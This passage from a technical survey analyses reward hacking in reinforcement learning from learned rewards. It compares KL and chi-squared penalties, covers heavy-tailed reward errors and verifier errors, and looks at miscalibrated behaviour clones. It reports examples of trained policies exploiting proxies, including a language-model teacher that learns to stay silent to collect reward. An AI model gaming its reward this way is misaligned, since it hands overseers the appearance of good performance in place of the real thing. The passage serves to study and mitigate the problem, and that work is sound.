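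In the truck example at β = 0.1, the multipliers are 0.24 for staying in the lane, 2.74 for overtaking and 12.74 for using the shoulder. The policy overtakes 82% of the time, uses the shoulder 1.3% of the time, and earns a true reward of 0.878. The best β is about 0.076, which gives 0.951. The best KL-penalized policy in the earlier table earned 0.679, because under KL the shoulder became common before overtaking had replaced staying in the lane. (Laidlaw and colleagues penalize the square root of χ², which changes the policy that each β produces but not the range of policies on offer.)

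The chatbot results agree with this. The chi-squared penalty beat the reference at five neighboring strengths spanning a factor of 100, while the KL penalty did so at only two. At the strength with the best median for each penalty, a language model judge preferred the trained chatbot's replies to the reference's in 52 to 54% of cases across the five chi-squared runs. The KL runs ranged from 12 to 54%, so at least one had exploited the proxy.

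On the longer tasks, chi-squared had a large advantage in the gridworld (9.17 against 6.86) and a small one in glucose control, where most of the improvement came from measuring closeness on visited states rather than actions.

### When the good policy is also far away

A penalty on the states a policy visits can separate a good policy from an exploiting one only if the good policy is closer to the reference. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four gridworlds. For each world, they trained a reference policy in a version without the exploit, a second policy on the flawed reward, and a third on the true reward. They then looked for any penalty weight β at which the penalized objective ranked the true-reward policy above the other two.

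Often no such β existed. When the policies' action probabilities rose smoothly with estimated value, none of the ten runs had one in three of the four worlds, and all ten did in the fourth. With nearly deterministic policies, a penalty on √χ² worked in 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of the runs in the four worlds, and a penalty on KL worked in 40%, 50%, 0% and 0%.

This test is stricter than it needs to be, since it considers only three policies per run, and a policy between the reference and the best one might still be a safe improvement. It does show how much the outcome depends on the reference. One of the worlds was a tomato-watering task like the one where ORPO did well. In ORPO's version, Laidlaw and colleagues made their reference by training on the true reward and adding 10% random actions, so the good policy was already close to it.

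### Estimating visits from a fixed log

ORPO runs the new policy in every round, which a designer who has only logged data can't do. Such a designer can instead run the policy in a learned model of the environment and compare the states it visits there with those in the demonstrations, as CLARE does. Errors in the model then distort which states the policy appears to visit.

The alternative is a family of methods called DICE (distribution correction estimation), which estimate w = ρ/ρ_D, the ratio of the policy's visits to the log's, without a model. As *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) explains, they rely on an identity about flow: a policy can be in a state only because it started there or because it arrived from another state. For any function f of states and actions, this implies

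average over the log of w(s, a)·[ f(s, a) − γ·f(s′, a′) ] = (1 − γ)·(average of f(s₀, a₀))

where s′ is the recorded next state, s₀ is a starting state, and a′ and a₀ are actions that the new policy would choose. Only w is unknown, so the methods search for a w that satisfies the equation for many different f.

The lane-and-shoulder task shows why this can work. Suppose the log comes from the driver who leaves the lane 1% of the time, and the designer wants to know x, the share of time that a policy that leaves 2% of the time would spend in the lane. The car starts in the lane in 99.5% of cases, so x = 0.01·0.995 + 0.99·0.98·x, which gives x = 0.334. The designer can calculate this without running the new policy because the log shows what happens after the car stays or leaves.

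OptiDICE, which *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on, optimizes the visits directly. It looks for the occupancy measure with the highest return minus β times its divergence from the log, among those that satisfy the flow identity. With a chi-squared penalty, the solution is the straight-line formula from the single-decision case, with an advantage in place of r(a) − r̄:

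w(s, a) = max{ 0, 1 + e(s, a)/(2β) },  where e(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·(average of ν(s′)) − ν(s)

Here ν is a value function that the method learns along with w. A final step turns the ratios into a policy, for example by cloning each recorded action with weight w.

All of this requires the log to contain every state-action pair that the policy would visit. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey, notes that the ratio of long-run visits doesn't grow with the length of the task, but that its estimate has a large variance when the policy and the log overlap little. By a standard rule of thumb, reweighting n samples leaves about n/(1 + χ²) useful ones. For the steering bias, χ² is 54, so a million recorded steps leave about 18,000 useful ones. For the truck policy at β = 0.25, they leave about 1,300. The estimate is therefore least reliable for policies far from the data,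 which are the ones the penalty is meant to discourage. Capping the largest ratios reduces the variance, but it also makes a distant policy appear closer than it is.

*Average-DICE* (2025) estimates the ratio for states by regression, and *Dual-Force* (2025) uses DICE to reweight recorded transitions while training several different behaviors under an imitation constraint. *Semi-gradient DICE* reports strong offline performance for a variant that holds part of the equation fixed during each update. This variant's ratios may not satisfy the flow identity exactly, so a high return doesn't show that the method controlled which states the policy visited. Laidlaw and colleagues leave offline algorithms to future work. When the reward is inferred from a fixed log, the case for penalizing differences in state visits still rests mainly on their theorem and on experiments in which the policy could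 be run.

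## Which reward errors get past the constraint?

Some errors in the learned reward get past the constraint even when it penalizes changes in the states a policy visits as well as in its actions. Some are so large that a policy can gain reward from them while hardly changing its behavior. Others reward faults that the demonstrators already had, and a policy that stays close to the demonstrators keeps those faults.

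### Extreme errors

A distribution has a *light tail* if the chance of a value above x shrinks at least exponentially as x grows, and a *heavy tail* if that chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025), 10,000 draws from a bell curve, which has a light tail, spanned less than 10, while 10,000 draws from a heavy-tailed distribution included values around 400.

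Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely when the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. In that case, for any target reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a threshold t, and raise the total probability of all actions with a learned reward above t to c/t, keeping their relative frequencies. These actions then contribute at least (c/t)·t = c to the expected learned reward. If the reference policy gives them a total probability of p(t), the KL divergence is about

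(c/t) · log[ (c/t) / p(t) ]

With a heavy tail, log(1/p(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. Suppose the chance of a learned reward above t is 1/t³, and c is 10:

| Threshold t | Probability of actions above t | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

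In every row, the expected learned reward rises by about 15. If the chance of a reward above t were e^(−t) instead, the same construction would require a KL divergence of nearly 10 at any high threshold. With a heavy tail, the objective "learned reward minus β times KL" has no maximum at any β, because the sum Z in the formula for the best policy is infinite. This remains true if the KL divergence compares occupancy measures instead of actions. A chi-squared limit works here because the rewards have a finite variance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, a gain of 15 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300.

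The policy in the last row differs from the reference policy in only one decision in 100,000, so its true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its expected value approaches the reference policy's as the KL divergence approaches zero. They call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The name is a little misleading, since the policy fails to improve but may do little harm. But if true losses are also heavy-tailed, a KL limit doesn't restrict them either.

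The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence both grow during training, which could still improve the true reward. Their version for sequences of actions also makes two assumptions that fit text generation but not driving: each action leads to one known next state, and the return depends only on the final state.

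A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post about the same theorem, objected in the comments that a policy would have to sample the extreme rewards in training before it could learn to seek them, and that people could easily spot such outliers. Someone conceded in reply that detection would be difficult rather than impossible, but suggested that future training methods might be harder for people to inspect. The objection seems right for present methods. A designer who trains a policy offline can at least record the highest learned rewards and look at what produced them.

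### Light tails help if the errors are independent

Write the learned reward as V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The best KL-penalized policy multiplies each reference probability by

exp( (V + X)/β ) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β)

and rescales. If X is independent of V under the reference policy, the second factor doesn't affect how V is distributed. As long as the tails are light enough for the averages to exist, the policy therefore earns exactly the true reward that a perfect learned reward would have given at the same β.

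For example, suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At β = 0.5, the expected true reward and the expected error both rise to 2, so the learned reward overstates the gain by a factor of two. Optimization still helps, but the policy moves twice as far in KL as it needed to for that gain. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V has no upper limit, the expected true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero.

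Independence is a strong assumption, but it isn't enough to assume only that the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. In an example from the same paper, V follows the same bell curve, while X has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. These errors meet both conditions, but nearly all the highest scores come from mediocre actions with large positive errors. At β = 0.5, the expected true reward is 0.49 instead of 2.

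Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that accepts only scores above a rising threshold, and they say its true reward in this example approaches 0. The limit is 1, because among the mediocre actions, those with V near 1 can pass the threshold with a slightly smaller error. Their conclusion still holds, since no amount of optimization gets the true reward above 1. They also suggest that dependence between errors and true reward explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true reward fall even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

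### Measurements on reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for chatbots, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion (Starling 7B-alpha). They scored 30,000 random sequences of tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. The distributions of the smaller model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on the chatbot's text looked like bell curves. The shape of the distribution was ambiguous for Starling's scores on random text.

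Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so the researchers also searched for sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chatbot but gain less than 0.03 in expected reward. The theorem requires the opposite, a large gain from a small divergence. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

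Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. They then made the tails heavier by raising scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. When they optimized these scores with a KL penalty, true reward, as estimated by a stronger reward model, rose and then collapsed. A test that checks only how a reward ranks behaviors can't detect this kind of fault.

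In a second experiment, a language model learned to produce token sequences, often nonsense, that an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored too highly. Under a KL penalty, the reward distribution developed a heavier upper tail during training, and the score from an outside reward model rose and then fell. Reward tails therefore depend on the policy, and measuring them on ordinary text may not reveal a problem that optimization later creates. The theorem's condition is about tails under the reference policy, so this experiment doesn't show that it held.

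Zhang and colleagues recommend replacing KL with a *Rényi divergence*, a family that includes KL at order 1 and log(1 + χ²) at order 2. Higher orders penalize large probability ratios more heavily. They prove that for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also limits the gain in learned reward. In both experiments, the stand-in for true reward rose and leveled off under these penalties instead of falling. But both experiments used β = 1 throughout, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL for the same policy, so some of the benefit may have come from a stronger constraint rather than better treatment of the tails.

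"Heavy tail" means different things in different papers. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) study rewards between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum. By their measure, tails varied widely across 500 prompts, so they adjust the penalty for each prompt, moving from KL toward chi-squared as the tail gets heavier. Their results can't show whether rare, enormous errors occur.

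None of these measurements involves a reward inferred from demonstrations. For a single decision, exact maximum-entropy inference bases each action's reward on the logarithm of its frequency. A frequency can't exceed 1, so the reward has a ceiling. Extremely high rewards would have to come from a network that fits the frequencies badly, most likely where demonstrations are sparse.

### What bounding the reward achieves

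Limiting rewards to a fixed interval rules out the catastrophic result. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a policy at a KL divergence of 0.0003 can change its expected reward by at most √(2·KL), or about 0.024. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests either bounding the reward or capping how much more likely any action can become, as a quantilizer does. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) also recommends a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off, because very high scores can stop reflecting quality.

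The post's two remedies are closely related. If learned rewards span a range R, then for a single decision the best KL-penalized policy makes no action more than exp(R/β) times as likely as the reference policy does. In the truck example, R is 2.5, so the cap is about 12 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.25. A bounded reward with a small β therefore permits ordinary exploitation, as in the truck example, where the car ended up on the shoulder.

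Over many steps, the cap depends on the range of Q instead of the range of r. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, Q can span 200, and the cap becomes exp(200/β). Bounding each step's reward therefore provides almost no protection of this kind unless the designer also raises β to match the horizon.

Bounding the reward can introduce new errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program whose reward clips profits and losses. Because actual financial returns are heavy-tailed, clipping removes the program's incentive to prepare for huge gains or losses. Similarly, a floor on a self-driving car's reward could make the penalty for a fatal crash no larger than the penalty for a dented door.

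### Bad habits keep their share

The constraint works differently when a fault is already common in the demonstrations. The best KL-penalized policy multiplies each action's reference probability by a factor that depends only on the action's learned reward. Two actions with equal learned rewards therefore keep the same probability ratio as in the reference policy, whatever the value of β.

Suppose that at a stop sign, drivers stop fully 60% of the time, roll through slowly 30% of the time, and wait far too long the other 10%. The learned reward is 1 for both stopping and rolling, and 0 for waiting. At β = 0.5, the optimized policy waits only 1.5% of the time, but rolls through 32.8% of the time. As β approaches zero, waiting disappears and rolling rises to 33.3%, because the learned reward scores rolling as highly as stopping. A very large β only returns rolling to the original 30%. A chi-squared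 penalty also keeps the ratio of full stops to rolls at 2 to 1, since its multiplier also depends only on the learned reward.

Rare good behavior has the same problem. He and colleagues point out that if two images have equal reward but one is far less likely under the reference model, it remains far less likely in the optimized model. Similarly, if a common maneuver scored as well as a careful one that few drivers use, the careful one would stay rare even if the learned reward valued it correctly.

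Equal rewards are a relatively favorable case. If most drivers rolled through, maximum-entropy inference would assign the higher reward to rolling through, as it did to staying behind the truck when the drivers were timid. The optimized policy would then roll through even more often than the drivers did.

### What happens when training never reaches the optimum

The ratio result describes the exact optimum, which a neural network may never reach. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested what training does in practice. They used reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer, a common way to train language models on mathematics and programming.

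The experiment used a very small model with 101,706 parameters, 64 single-digit multiplication problems and 100 possible answers, so every probability could be calculated exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong one. Before reinforcement learning, the wrong answers made up 12.8% of the probability the model gave to accepted answers, averaged over the problems. According to the ratio result, this share should stay the same.

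Without a KL penalty, the share depended on how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer. If each accepted wrong answer belonged to a single problem, the share fell to 2.5%. If all 64 problems accepted the same one, the share ended at 16.0%, too uncertain to distinguish from the starting value. At a higher learning rate, the share in the second case rose by 60 percentage points. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the dependence disappeared.

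The copies suggest that shared parameters are the cause. Training that makes an answer more or less likely on one problem can have the same effect on others, so a wrong answer that the checker accepts once and rejects 63 times tends to become less likely. By the same reasoning, a network might unlearn a bad driving habit that the learned reward penalizes at every junction but one, yet strengthen a bad habit that the reward does not penalize anywhere. Nobody has tested this on driving or on a reward inferred from demonstrations.

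A KL penalty was harmful when the reward accepted wrong answers that differed from problem to problem. Without the penalty (β = 0), training removed most of these answers and accuracy was 97.8%. At β = 0.3, the share of wrong answers was back at its original level and accuracy was 82.1%. Staying close to the reference helps only if the reference has a better mix of good and bad behavior than training would reach without the penalty.

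### Why the learned reward can't identify the habit

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study when the reward from the same kind of checker rises while correctness falls. Let p be the probability that the checker accepts an answer, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the probability of a correct answer is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while q rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the reward rises, but the share of correct answers falls from 45% to 42%.

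The training record can't show which reward errors get past the constraint, because nothing in it depends on which accepted answers are correct. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using this record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking a loss of correct answers. If a method makes one accepted answer less likely and keeps another, it helps when the first is wrong and the second is correct, but does harm when the reverse is true. Regularization has the same limitation because it uses only the policy and the checker's reward.

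The same argument applies to the stop sign. The log and the learned reward could be the same whether full stops or rolling stops are right, so an algorithm would train the same policy in both cases. Designers usually know something about traffic law, and the proof doesn't rule out using that knowledge, because it requires success under every possible assignment of right and wrong.

Moya and colleagues' remedy is to have people check a sample of the accepted answers for correctness, then use those labels to correct each training update. In experiments that included a language model, the correction reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers. For a driving policy, the equivalent would be to have people judge some of the maneuvers that the learned reward favors.

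### Small average errors and large losses

The policy could have a large *regret* even if the learned reward almost perfectly matched people's scores on a sample of recorded decisions. Regret is the gap between the policy's true reward and that of the best available policy.

In the truck example, the learned reward is wrong only about the shoulder, which the reference policy rarely uses, so the average absolute error is 0.005. Without a constraint, the optimized policy always chooses the shoulder and earns −2. Overtaking in the next lane would earn 1, so the regret is 3. If the reference policy used the shoulder once in a million decisions, the average error would be 0.000005 and the regret would still be 3. A random sample of 100,000 scored decisions would have about a 90% chance of not including the shoulder.

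A small enough error does guarantee low regret when there are finitely many actions and the reference policy takes all of them. Let ε be the average absolute error and p_min the probability of the rarest action. The absolute errors on any two actions sum to at most ε/p_min, so the regret can't exceed ε/p_min. To guarantee a regret below 0.1 in the truck example, ε would have to be below 0.0001. The required accuracy depends on the probability of the rarest action, which is usually the one with the least data.

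A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem if the learned reward is unbounded. Keep β = 1 and the rewards for the two ordinary actions, and ask how high the shoulder's learned reward must be for the optimized policy to use the shoulder 90% of the time:

| Reference probability of the shoulder | Learned reward needed | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 9.8 | 0.012 |
| 1 in a million | 16.7 | 0.000019 |
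| 1 in a billion | 23.6 | 0.000000026 |

As the action becomes rarer, the needed reward grows only logarithmically, while the error's weight in the average shrinks in proportion to the action's probability. So for any fixed β, the average error can be as small as we like while the policy earns about −1.7. Unlike the policy in the heavy-tailed construction, this one ends up far from the reference, with a KL divergence of about 12 in the middle row. A designer who monitored the divergence would notice this, and a hard KL limit could prevent it.

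Under a chi-squared penalty, the reward needed grows in proportion to the action's rarity, so this construction fails. For the policy to use the shoulder 90% of the time, the average error must be at least about 0.9β, however rare the shoulder is. With the learned reward of 16.7 from the middle row and β = 1, the optimized policy would use the shoulder about 9 times in a million.

Bounding the reward also restores a guarantee under KL. Since no action becomes more than exp(R/β) times as likely, the average error under the optimized policy is at most exp(R/β)·ε, and the policy's true reward can fall below the reference policy's by at most

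( 1 + exp(R/β) ) · ε

In the truck example, this allows a loss of 0.07 at β = 1, 0.75 at β = 0.5 and 110 at β = 0.25. The last figure is useless because true rewards in the example span only 3.

These guarantees against loss don't ensure that the policy is close to the best one. Hsu and colleagues prove a bound on regret in which one term multiplies the root-mean-square error on reference behavior by √(1 + χ²), as in the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz bound. Another term grows with the ratio of the best policy's probabilities to the reference policy's, averaged under the best policy. If the demonstrators rarely did what would have been best, this term can be large even when the learned reward is accurate.

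## What if the reference policy is itself a poor copy of the demonstrator?

The guarantees so far limit how far the optimized policy moves from the reference policy, but designers care about how far it is from the demonstrator. The reference is only a model of the demonstrator, fitted to a finite log, so a policy can stay close to it and still do things the demonstrator never would.

### Close to the clone, far from the drivers

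Suppose the log contains 997 decisions behind a slow truck. The drivers stayed in the lane 699 times and overtook 298 times. They never used the hard shoulder, and they never would. A clone based on raw frequencies would give the shoulder a probability of zero. Designers usually avoid exact zeros, because a single new recording of such an action would make the clone's error infinite. One common fix is to add one to every count:

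π_ref(a|s) = (times the drivers took a in s + 1) / (times the log contains s + number of actions)

The result is 0.700, 0.299 and 0.001, which is the reference policy of the truck example. The KL divergence from the drivers to this clone is only 0.001. At β = 0.25, the optimized policy used the shoulder 88% of the time, and its divergence from the clone was 5.8. Its divergence from the drivers is infinite because they never use the shoulder.

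Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality: if A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be far from C. KL divergence doesn't obey it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove this with two outcomes. Let the demonstrator never take some action, and let the clone and the policy both take it with probability ε/2, where ε is at most 1. Then

- KL(demonstrator ‖ clone) = −log(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε
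- KL(policy ‖ clone) = 0
- KL(policy ‖ demonstrator) = ∞

Cloning keeps KL(demonstrator ‖ clone) small and the penalty keeps KL(policy ‖ clone) small, but neither limits KL(policy ‖ demonstrator).

Testing on held-out drives can show a designer which of two clones is closer to the drivers, but not how close either one is. *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* (2026) explains that a clone's expected log loss is the demonstrator's own randomness plus KL(demonstrator ‖ clone). In the truck example, the drivers' randomness accounts for 0.610 of the 0.611 loss, but a designer would know only the total.

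A designer could also skip the clone. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that computing KL(policy ‖ demonstrator) requires the demonstrator's probabilities, but the recordings are enough to evaluate a policy by KL(demonstrator ‖ policy), the forward KL. This removes one source of error, but forward KL only weakly discourages actions the demonstrator rarely takes.

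### What more demonstrations guarantee

With more data, the clone gives less probability to actions that the drivers never take, though the improvement can be slow. At β = 0.25, optimizing for the learned reward multiplies the odds of using the shoulder rather than overtaking by 2,981. For the optimized policy to use the shoulder only a hundredth as often as it overtakes, the log would need about a million decisions in this one situation.

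*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) gives a general rate for the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the clone, summed over all the steps of a drive. With S states, A actions, H steps and N recorded drives, this sum shrinks in proportion to S·A·H/N, apart from logarithmic factors, and the paper shows that the rate can't be improved much. For large state spaces, a similar result replaces the number of states with the number of features, if the demonstrator's log-probabilities are linear in those features.

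The rate is more useful than the bound. For 1,000 states, 3 actions, 90 steps and 200,000 drives, the rate S·A·H/N is 1.35. With its constants and logarithms, the bound is about 4,700 at 95% confidence, which is uninformative in this example because the divergence for this kind of clone can't exceed about 1,100.

They then show how the clone's error affects the optimized policy, and the proof is short. The policy maximizes J(π) − β·KL(π ‖ clone), to within some training error. The demonstrator's own policy is one of the candidates, so

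J(policy) − β·KL(policy ‖ clone) ≥ J(demonstrator) − β·KL(demonstrator ‖ clone) − training error

Dropping the policy's penalty, which is never negative, gives

J(policy) ≥ J(demonstrator) − β·KL(demonstrator ‖ clone) − training error

The clone's error is measured by the penalty that the demonstrator would incur for behaving normally. Cloning minimizes this penalty, so it shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, and a designer can use a larger penalty weight β. With the best choice of β, the number of trial drives needed to reach a given performance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations.

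That result assumes that the agent practices in the real environment and observes the true reward. If J is the return under the learned reward, the same inequality guarantees only that the policy does about as well as the demonstrator on that learned reward. A policy that exploits the learned reward can easily do this.

Tiapkin and colleagues also study a reward learned from people's comparisons of pairs of drives generated by the clone. With enough comparisons, and with a number of demonstrations that grows as H²·S·A divided by the permitted error, the penalty keeps the policy where the comparisons make the reward accurate, so they need no further pessimism about the reward. This guarantee doesn't carry over to a reward inferred from demonstrations alone, because it relies on those comparisons.

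The divergence in these results is also an average over the states the demonstrator visits. We can infer almost nothing from it about the clone's behavior in other states, where the clone can fail in two opposite ways.

### An overconfident clone

For continuous actions such as steering, the clone is often a neural network that outputs the center μ and the width σ of a bell curve. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that the width collapses toward zero in states far from the demonstrations, so the clone's predictions are most confident where it has the least data. This happens because training fits the network to the recorded actions and doesn't constrain the width in other states.

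The KL divergence from a policy with center m and width w to this clone is

log(σ/w) + (w² + (m − μ)²)/(2σ²) − ½

Suppose the clone and the policy each choose a car's sideways shift from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and their means are 2 cm apart. The KL divergence of the policy from the clone is 0.5. If the car drifts somewhere unfamiliar and the clone's standard deviation falls to 0.2 cm, the divergence rises to about 97, even if the policy's distribution and the clone's mean stay the same.

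Training adjusts each sampled action a in the direction

slope of Q − β·(a − μ)/σ² − β·(slope of log π)

The last term keeps the policy from becoming too narrow. The middle term pulls the action toward the clone's center, and at a fixed distance this pull grows as 1/σ². In the steering example, it rises from 0.5β to 50β. A pull that strong can easily outweigh Q, even though the center is only a guess.

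Rudner and colleagues first tested the effect of the clone's variance on simulated walking and running robots. They centered the clone on a policy with 60% of the best possible performance and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. As the variance fell, the penalties and gradients exploded, and the returns collapsed or stagnated. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

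A second test, in which a simulated robot hand opens a door, isolates the effect of the width more cleanly. Every reference policy had the same center, which on its own opened the door about 80% of the time. With widths from standard neural-network methods, including ensembles, the trained policy never succeeded more than about 20% of the time. When the widths grew with distance from the data, it succeeded nearly every time. Training with a badly calibrated reference policy therefore produced a policy much worse than the reference policy itself.

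The collapse occurred in the door experiment even though the networks already had a minimum variance of about 0.01. Rewarding the clone for randomness, penalizing large network weights and averaging several networks didn't reliably prevent it either. Using a distribution with heavier tails than the bell curve made the collapse less severe but didn't eliminate it.

Their remedy is a *Gaussian process*, which predicts an action from the recorded actions in similar states. With a single recorded state, the variance of its prediction in a new state is v·(1 − k²), where v is the variance without any data and k is the similarity of the two states, from 0 to 1. The variance therefore rises from almost zero near the recorded state to v far from it. On the door task, this method reached a 90% success rate within 100,000 steps of practice, a quarter of what the best earlier method needed. For one running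 robot, a single recorded run worked as well as fifteen.

The method gets slow with large logs. With 15,000 recorded steps, a round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12. The computation needed to evaluate the reference grows with the square of the number of steps, so a driving log of 18 million steps would need over a million times as much as 15,000 steps.

A more basic reason to hesitate before using it with a reward inferred from a log is that the agent in these experiments practiced online with the true reward. Weakening the penalty in unfamiliar states let that agent explore and learn what worked there. Offline, the penalty is weak exactly where the learned reward is least reliable, so the policy can pursue a reward that is only a guess. Narrowing the clone doesn't solve this, because it then pulls the policy toward an action that is also a guess. A penalty on the states visited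 avoids part of this dilemma by discouraging the policy from entering unfamiliar states.

The clone's overconfidence can also corrupt the reward. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes a method that inverts the KL formula. It assumes the clone is already optimal and uses a multiple of log(clone's probability / uniform probability) as the reward. This reward is meant to encourage the agent to stay near the demonstrations and return to them, but that depends on the clone becoming less certain away from the data. If the clone's width instead shrank tenfold there, its density at the center would be ten times higher, and the reward for following it would be higher off the data than on it.

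*Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) uses demonstrations selectively, according to their estimated performance. This could help with poor demonstrations if the reward is right, but an error in a learned reward would also distort the estimates.

### A clone that leaves room for simple behavior

The add-one clone fails in the opposite direction. In a state that the log doesn't contain, it gives each of the three actions a probability of ⅓. A policy that always uses the shoulder there has a KL divergence from the clone of only log 3, or about 1.1. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) notes, in its analysis of imitation with a learned reward, that a KL penalty toward a uniform reference is a bonus for randomness, apart from a constant.

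Cohen and colleagues argue that better reasoning about uncertainty doesn't remove this problem. They consider an ideal *Bayesian imitator*, which averages the predictions of every possible computer program, weighted by how well each has predicted the demonstrator so far. Before the imitator sees any data, an n-bit program has weight 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more.

Their theorem concerns the first occurrence of some event E, such as snow in a log of dry roads. Take any level of return below the best achievable one. Some policy exceeds that level after E, and its total KL divergence from the imitator, in bits, is less than

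K(U) + K(E) + K(x) + d

K(U) is the length of the shortest program that computes the reward being maximized, and K(E) is the length of the shortest one that recognizes the event. K(x) is the length for a number that combines the target return with the probability the imitator gave to everything so far. The constant d covers some general-purpose code. (One bit is 0.69 in the units used so far.)

The proof builds the policy's excuse into the imitator:

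1. Take any program that predicts the drivers. Write a second one that makes the same predictions until it first snows, and afterwards predicts that the driver will maximize the reward.
2. The second program is longer by at most the sum above. If that sum is 50 bits, its weight starts at no less than 2⁻⁵⁰ of the first program's weight.
3. It has never snowed, so both programs have predicted equally well, and the data haven't changed the ratio.
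4. When it snows, at least 2⁻⁵⁰ of the imitator's total weight therefore predicts reward maximization. No sequence of actions by the maximizing policy can be more than 2⁵⁰ times as likely under that policy as under the imitator, so the total divergence is at most 50 bits.

At β = 1, the penalty for this is equivalent to losing at most 34.7 in learned return, however long it goes on. If maximizing the reward gained 0.1 per step over normal driving, the policy would offset that penalty in 35 seconds at ten steps a second. The drivers' actual habits in snow don't affect this, because the log contains no driving in snow.

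More data doesn't fix this either. The number of demonstrations affects the bound only because simple events that haven't happened yet become harder to find as more of them occur. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This is consistent with the S·A·H/N rate, because with finitely many states a large enough log eventually covers everything the demonstrator encounters, while the theorem is about a world that can always produce something new. Driving looks more like the second case. Cohen and colleagues mention that developers of self-driving cars keep running into unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

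The theorem's practical importance is less clear. No computer can run the ideal imitator, and the theorem proves that a policy exists without showing that training would find it. The theorem is also weak if the reward is complicated. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that observes its reward and adds it up, which takes very little code. A reward inferred from demonstrations is usually a large neural network, so K(U) could be enormous. However, a program might describe the reward more briefly by rerunning the inference on the recorded history.

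A situation too strange for the clone is often too strange for the learned reward as well. This doesn't make the policy safe, because it would then be maximizing a guess at the reward under a weak constraint.

Switching to another divergence doesn't necessarily help. Under a limit on total variation distance, only the actions with the highest value provably become more likely, even if the reference copies the demonstrator perfectly. A chi-squared penalty on whole sequences of actions might do better, since the divergence could reach about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, where KL reaches only 50 bits.

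### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Mixtral, an openly available language model. In simulated conversations, Mixtral wrote the student's lines and an agent trained online wrote the teacher's. The agent earned more reward when a small classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. The reference policy was Mixtral without the extra training. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune, so they designed the policy to keep the KL divergence over each whole conversation within a budget of 10 or 20.

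The trained teacher often said nothing. If the student also says nothing, the classifier treats the reply as neutral and the teacher gets half the maximum reward. The teacher used much of its KL budget in the first few turns to establish the pattern of silence. Continuing the pattern then added little KL divergence, because Mixtral now gave silence a high probability. In conversations twice as long with the same total budget, the teacher was silent at least as often. A language model judge rated the original Mixtral better than the trained teacher in 85% of comparisons at a budget of 10 and 89% at a budget of 20.

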